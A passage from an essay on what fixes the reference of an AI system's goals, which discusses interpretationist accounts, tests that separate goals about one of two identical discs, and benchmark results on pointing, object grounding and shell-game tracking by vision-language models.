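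Interpretationists start from behaviour instead. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This could explain how a name refers when a model introduces it for a new thing, as models sometimes do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise this as a puzzle, because such a name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. If the model has intentions of its own, it can name things as people do.

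But the same behaviour can fit several goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze wants that particular piece or would run after a replacement. An engineer could put similar questions to an AI:

| Test | Goal about A | Goal about the disc on the shelf | Goal about any such disc |
|---|---|---|---|
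| Someone openly carries A away and puts B on the shelf | Follows A | Guards B | Guards either |
| Someone makes the same exchange in secret | Guards B | Guards B | Guards B |
| A melts in full view while B is in danger elsewhere | Has nothing left to protect | Has nothing left to protect | Goes to save B |

The open exchange and the melting separate the three goals. No test of this kind could distinguish a goal about A from a goal about "the disc that caused my first images", unless someone had tampered with the images. As before, nothing in a machine's behaviour or internal states could show whether it was AI 1 guarding A or AI 2 guarding B.

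Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples don't quite support this because, as they say themselves, failing to measure something is no evidence that it is absent. AI 1's camera recorded one particular disc, and that is a fact even though nobody could discover which disc it was by testing AI 1.

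### Questions that designate a goal

A proposal from 2025 applies Kripke's notion of rigidity to the questions a system asks. Suppose an organism, Fred, has the sole goal of finding food. If all food is red and nothing else is, Fred could find it by asking "what is red?" or "what has nutritional value for Fred?" The first question fails wherever food is blue, but the second bears on Fred's goal in every situation in which Fred has that goal, so it supposedly designates the goal rigidly. An observer could turn the food blue and see whether Fred still chases red things. Such experiments can show that a question was only a stand-in, but they can't prove that it wasn't, because no observer can try every possible change.

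This seems a sensible way to catch an AI that follows a stand-in for its goal, but it is less convincing as an account of what a goal is about. A thief and a guard may both ask "where is disc A?" and want opposite things. The questions also contain words that already need a reference. In the standard theory, a question divides the possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. If "Alpha" stands for A, "Does Alpha survive?" groups the outcome in which both discs survive with the one in which only A does. If "Alpha" stands for B, it groups "both survive" with "only B survives". So asking the question can't be what makes "Alpha" stand for A.

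### Pointing at one of several things

Several experiments test whether models can find the object a person means when the words alone don't identify it. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPoint-Bench, a set of questions about images seen from the viewpoint of someone wearing smart glasses. In each image a hand points at something, and the question may call it "the object I am pointing at", "that thing over there" or just "this". The set has 10,567 simulated examples and 1,162 real ones that eight volunteers recorded in places such as shops, zoos and streets. In the simulation, a program draws a line from the fingertip to the target and discards the image if anything blocks the line.

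| | Simulated images | Real images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the best model without extra training | 57.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B before extra training | 58.3% | 64.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B after training on simulated images | 82.2% | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| Random answers | 31.1% | 28.9% | 30.2% |

The models often chose something near the hand or visually striking instead of following the line of the finger. Labs have since released stronger models. Most of the answers also depend on the target's type, so a model that picked the wrong one of two identical chairs could still get full marks.

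Experiments with robots have used objects that look alike. In one task in *Point What You Mean* (2025), a robot must pick up a particular bottle from eight identical ones by following a long description of its position. With detailed descriptions, vision-language models, which take both images and text, located the right target 60–70% of the time, but robots that received only text succeeded in 25% of attempts. When the target was on a plain surface with no landmarks, even the strongest models couldn't find it from a description. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) also had a robot choose among identical objects, and found that marking a point helped most when the object was unfamiliar or the words fitted several candidates. In *FAM-HRI* (2025), 32 people each selected pawns ten times by looking and speaking, with a success rate of 96%, and only physically guiding the robot's arm to the pawn worked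 better.

These results fit Strawson's view that descriptions eventually depend on something a person can point to. Recognising the same object later is a harder practical problem. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to search a new video for the exact bottle its user owns. The model can identify the bottle by a scratch or a label, but these would not distinguish it from a perfect duplicate.

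### Keeping track of identical cups

For identical objects that move, the only clue is the path each one takes. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested this with 50 videos of a ball under one of three identical cups and 50 of a card among three face-down cards. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and contains five swaps. To make sure that the answer is always recoverable, Liu and Lee require

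2*d* < Δ

where *d* is the furthest any object moves between two frames and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects. An object's next position is then at most *d* from its last one, while every other object's next position is at least Δ − *d* away, which is more than *d*. So the nearest match is always the right one. A swap that happens overnight with the camera off breaks this condition, and then no tracker can recover which disc is which.

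According to Liu and Lee, people find the game effortless. Every existing model they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most were nearly perfect when nobody moved the cups, but a single swap sharply lowered their accuracy. Earlier tests had not revealed this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on a set of real cup-game videos, but some of the cups were transparent or visibly different. On the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%.

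Models have improved quickly since then, at least when they can reason before answering. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, repeated the test in November and added longer games:

| Model | 5 swaps, cup video | 16 swaps, cup video | 50 swaps, series of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84% | 78% | 97% |
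| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96% | 34% | 40% |
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 91% | 99% |

Ye and colleagues made RecurrentVLM by modifying a small open model. An ordinary model has to use a deeper layer each time it combines a new swap with the result so far. Probes are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. In the fine-tuned but otherwise unmodified model, they found the ball's position about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps no layers were left. RecurrentVLM feeds each attention layer's output back into that layer as the video goes on, and a probe could read the ball's position from the same layer throughout a 100-swap game.

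None of these experiments tests what fixes reference. In each, the experimenters have already decided which object is the right one, and the score measures whether the model finds it. A model that loses track of the ball was still asked about that ball, and a perfect tracker on the duplicate Earth would follow B.

But tracking affects whether an AI with a goal about A can act on it. Suppose an AI watches two discs and correctly registers each swap with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two mistakes cancel out, so after *n* swaps the probability that it is still following A is

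½ + ½(2*p* − 1)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.95, this is about 80% after five swaps and barely above 50% after fifty. With *p* = 0.999, it is still about 95% after fifty. An AI that loses track will start adding observations of B to its file on Alpha. If the dominant source of a file determines what a name refers to, enough of these mistakes could, even without a thief, turn the AI's goal into one about B.
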